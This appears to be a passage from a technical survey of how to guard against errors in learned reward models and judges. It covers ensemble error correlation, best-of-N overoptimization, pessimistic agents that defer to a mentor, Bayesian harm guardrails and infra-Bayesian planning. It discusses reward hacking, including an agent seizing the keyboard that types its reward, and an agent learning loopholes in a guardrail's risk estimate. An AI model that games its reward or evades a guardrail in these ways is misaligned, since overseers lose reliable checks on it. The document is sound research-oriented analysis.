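No statistic computed from the judges' scores can recover an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives an answer a score of 5. The answer may be worth 5, or it may be worth 2 and every judge may overrate it by 3, and the scores would be the same. More generally, adding any function of the answer to its true quality and subtracting the same function from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Finding the shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

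The correlation ρ between the judges' errors determines how much an ensemble is worth. With errors of equal variance, J judges reduce the variance of the average error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. At ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth 1.67 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of judges can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 2.

### How search makes the error matter

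Afrin and Shihab then consider best-of-N sampling by the judges' average score, with K answers to choose from. The average score can overrate the chosen answer by no more than the largest average error among the K answers. Let v be the variance of the average error, and suppose that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For any positive λ, the expected largest error is then at most

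(log K)/λ + λv/2.

Setting λ to √(2 log K / v) minimizes this and gives a bound of √(2v log K). The table shows the bound when each judge's error has a variance of 1.

| Judges | Correlation | Worth in independent judges | Bound, K = 32 | Bound, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 2.65 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
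| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Going from 32 answers to 1,024 raises the bound by 41%, which more than cancels the benefit of going from one judge to a hundred correlated judges. On average, the true quality of the chosen answer falls short of the best of the K answers by at most twice the bound.

The bound is fairly loose. For ten equally good plans and a single judge it gives 2.15, while the exact figure from Smith and Winkler is 1.54. The bound also doesn't cover the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that use earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given the search's full history. Reinforcement learning can break that condition because it moves the policy towards answers that the judges overrate.

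### Measurements on real judges

In their first audit, Afrin and Shihab used four reward models from three model families, with a fifth model from another family standing in for true quality. The four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent reward models. With 32 answers to choose from, using all four reward models instead of one cut the overrating of the chosen answer by 33% for one small language model and 46% for another. The chosen answer's shortfall from the best available answer fell by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble can thus make scores more accurate without much improving the choice of answer.

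The figure of 1.5 could be too high or too low. Random noise in the stand-in affects every judge's measured error equally, so it looks exactly like a shared error and makes the judges seem less independent than they are. Any mistake the stand-in shares with the judges cancels out and goes undetected.

A second audit avoided this problem by using school mathematics questions with known answers. A small language model made 32 attempts at each of 120 test questions, and at least one attempt was correct on 44 of them. Choosing the attempt with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct answer on 12 questions. Choosing the attempt whose lowest score was highest gave 13, and using the best single judge gave 9. None of the five alternatives to the plain average, including a method designed to correct for shared errors, was reliably better. The five-judge average beat the typical single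 judge by 2.8 percentage points. Only about 3% of attempts were correct, so the test could not have detected small differences between the rules.

### Checking quality from outside

The most direct remedy is evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an exact-answer checker, human ratings or a trial on the real robot. This evidence has to cover what the optimised policy does, because judges that look accurate on ordinary answers may share an error that does little harm until half of all answers are lists.

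Two imperfect outside checks can still be useful if their errors are unrelated. Afrin and Shihab measure the judges' errors against each check, then calculate the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The checks' noise drops out because it is unrelated. In a simulation where the average error had a true variance of 0.625, one noisy check gave an estimate of 1.63 and two gave 0.62.

Finding two such checks is hard. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics questions and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was a poor guide to open-ended answers. Too little data is another obstacle. They derived a guarantee that assumes nothing about the errors' tails except that the errors lie within a known range, and tested it on 80 pairs of mathematics answers. The allowance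 for sampling error was 0.61, while the variance being bounded was typically 0.017, so all 855 versions of the guarantee were valid but uninformative. Afrin and Shihab estimate that an informative guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Measuring distance instead of disagreement

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend measures of uncertainty that explicitly track how far an answer is from the preference data. The penalties used by Laidlaw, Liu, Yu and their colleagues are of this kind. Max-min planning over correlated rewards goes furthest, because it allows the true reward to be arbitrarily low anywhere the reference policy never visits.

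Such a penalty applies even when all the reward models agree. Suppose a reference policy answers in lists 8% of the time, and a new policy does so 50% of the time but is otherwise unchanged. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies is 2.4, whatever scores the reward models give. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.4 with the true reward, max-min planning guarantees an improvement only when the normalised proxy return is above 1.42.

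A designer who penalises distance from the data must assume that errors grow with that distance and that the chosen measure captures the changes that matter. A measure based on an answer's topic, for example, would not detect a change in its length. Such penalties also discourage good departures from the data and do little about errors within it. If people already slightly overrate long answers, a modest increase in length incurs little penalty because it stays close to what they have seen and approved.

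### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Another approach is to still plan for the worst case, but over a class of environments so wide that it is very likely to include the true one. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent whose class can include every environment that a computer program could simulate. The agent gives each environment a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects environments from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches β, then plans for the worst of them.

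An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it can hand a decision to a mentor (a person or a trusted policy). To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one environment and one model of the mentor in proportion to their current probabilities. It defers if following that mentor in that environment would be worth more than its own worst-case value plus a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

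Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E within a chosen limit on computational complexity, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true environment. The constant c is the prior probability of a second environment, divided by w. This second environment is identical to the true one until E happens, and after that it gives zero reward forever.

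The second environment also explains why the result holds. No observation made before E happens can distinguish the two environments. If β is high enough, the disastrous version therefore stays in the set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or asks the mentor. Five neural networks trained on the same records include no such disastrous version, so they can all make confident predictions about an action that nobody has tried.

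The agent may need to be extremely cautious. If the true environment has a prior probability of one in a million and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee needs β to be 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first, so that the evidence raises the true environment's probability. If it reaches one half, β could be 0.99995. The same reasoning also discourages the agent from causing beneficial events that have never happened, since each has a disastrous version too. The agent can still improve on the mentor somewhat. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

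Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about reward hacking. An agent may be unable to tell whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or only on the number they type. If both hypotheses are in the set, taking over the keyboard has a low worst-case value, so the agent has no reason to try it.

The theorems assume that the class contains the true environment, that the class of mentor models contains the real mentor, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Nobody could compute the agent's plans for a class this wide, and the performance results give no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. A practical version would need a much smaller class, which might not contain the true environment.

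### Bounding harm over plausible theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail, a separate program that blocks actions that are too likely to cause harm. The guardrail ranks theories of the world by their probability given the data. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps.

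Suppose there are four theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 40% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps A and B and estimates the risk at 2%. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C, and the estimate rises to 40%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all four, and the estimate is 90%. The Bayesian average is 6.2%.

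Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never discards that theory and never underestimates the risk. This requires the true theory to have positive prior probability, so the class must contain it. If it does not, and the data are independent, the guardrail moves towards the theories that best predict the observations, which may still be wrong about harm.

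The experiment measured how cautious the guarantee makes the guardrail. An agent chose among ten gambles whose rewards depended on one of 1,024 equally likely hidden settings, and an unusually high reward counted as an explosion that ended the run. A 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. The true setting was always among the 1,024, so the method is overcautious even when its main assumption holds. With a large α, the estimate was at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. For actions with a 50% chance of harm, the estimate was usually too low.

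The guardrail must also compute the theories' probabilities and search for the most alarming plausible theory before each action. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate both steps with neural networks. They acknowledge an open problem with this approach, which is that the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. That would bring back the exploitation the guardrail was meant to prevent.

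### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy and Appel's theory of decision-making, infra-Bayesianism, weakens the assumption that the set contains the true environment. They argue that no class of hypotheses an agent can handle will include an exact description of the physical world, which is far more complex than the agent. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action instead of a single distribution. The true distribution only has to stay within those sets, and it may vary within them in any way, even in response to the agent's past actions.

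Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but only a set of probabilities can describe the people around it. Suppose one hypothesis is that people step out of the robot's way between 30% and 90% of the time. A route through a busy hall, worth 10 if they do and 0 if they don't, is then worth 3 in the worst case, so the robot prefers a corridor worth 5. If a narrower hypothesis, from 60% to 90%, is also true, the hall is worth at least 6. They show that an agent with low regret against every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

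Regret here is the gap between that guaranteed value and what the agent earns. For an environment with S states and A actions, over T episodes of H steps each, their bound on total regret is proportional to

H × √(S³ × A × T),

apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks with √T, and a hundred times as many episodes reduce it to a tenth. The algorithm that achieves this is not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can match its dependence on T is an open question.

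The weaker assumption can still fail. If every hypothesis gives a gripper at least a 90% chance of holding a box after touching it, but the gripper never holds it, then none of the hypotheses fits the truth and the guarantee no longer applies. The bound also limits only total losses over many episodes, so it allows serious failures while the agent is learning. Cohen and Hutter's agent would ask its mentor at that stage.

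*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. The agent averages over hypotheses when it has grounds to assign them probabilities and takes the worst case when it has none. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent keeps the value each hypothesis gave them as a fixed amount in its later calculations, so that its later choices stay consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. An ordinary robust MDP fixes how the environment responds to actions, but this agent can also handle environments that react to its policy, such as people who anticipate what it will do. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard agents, but it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it does not yet plan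 through a transition model.
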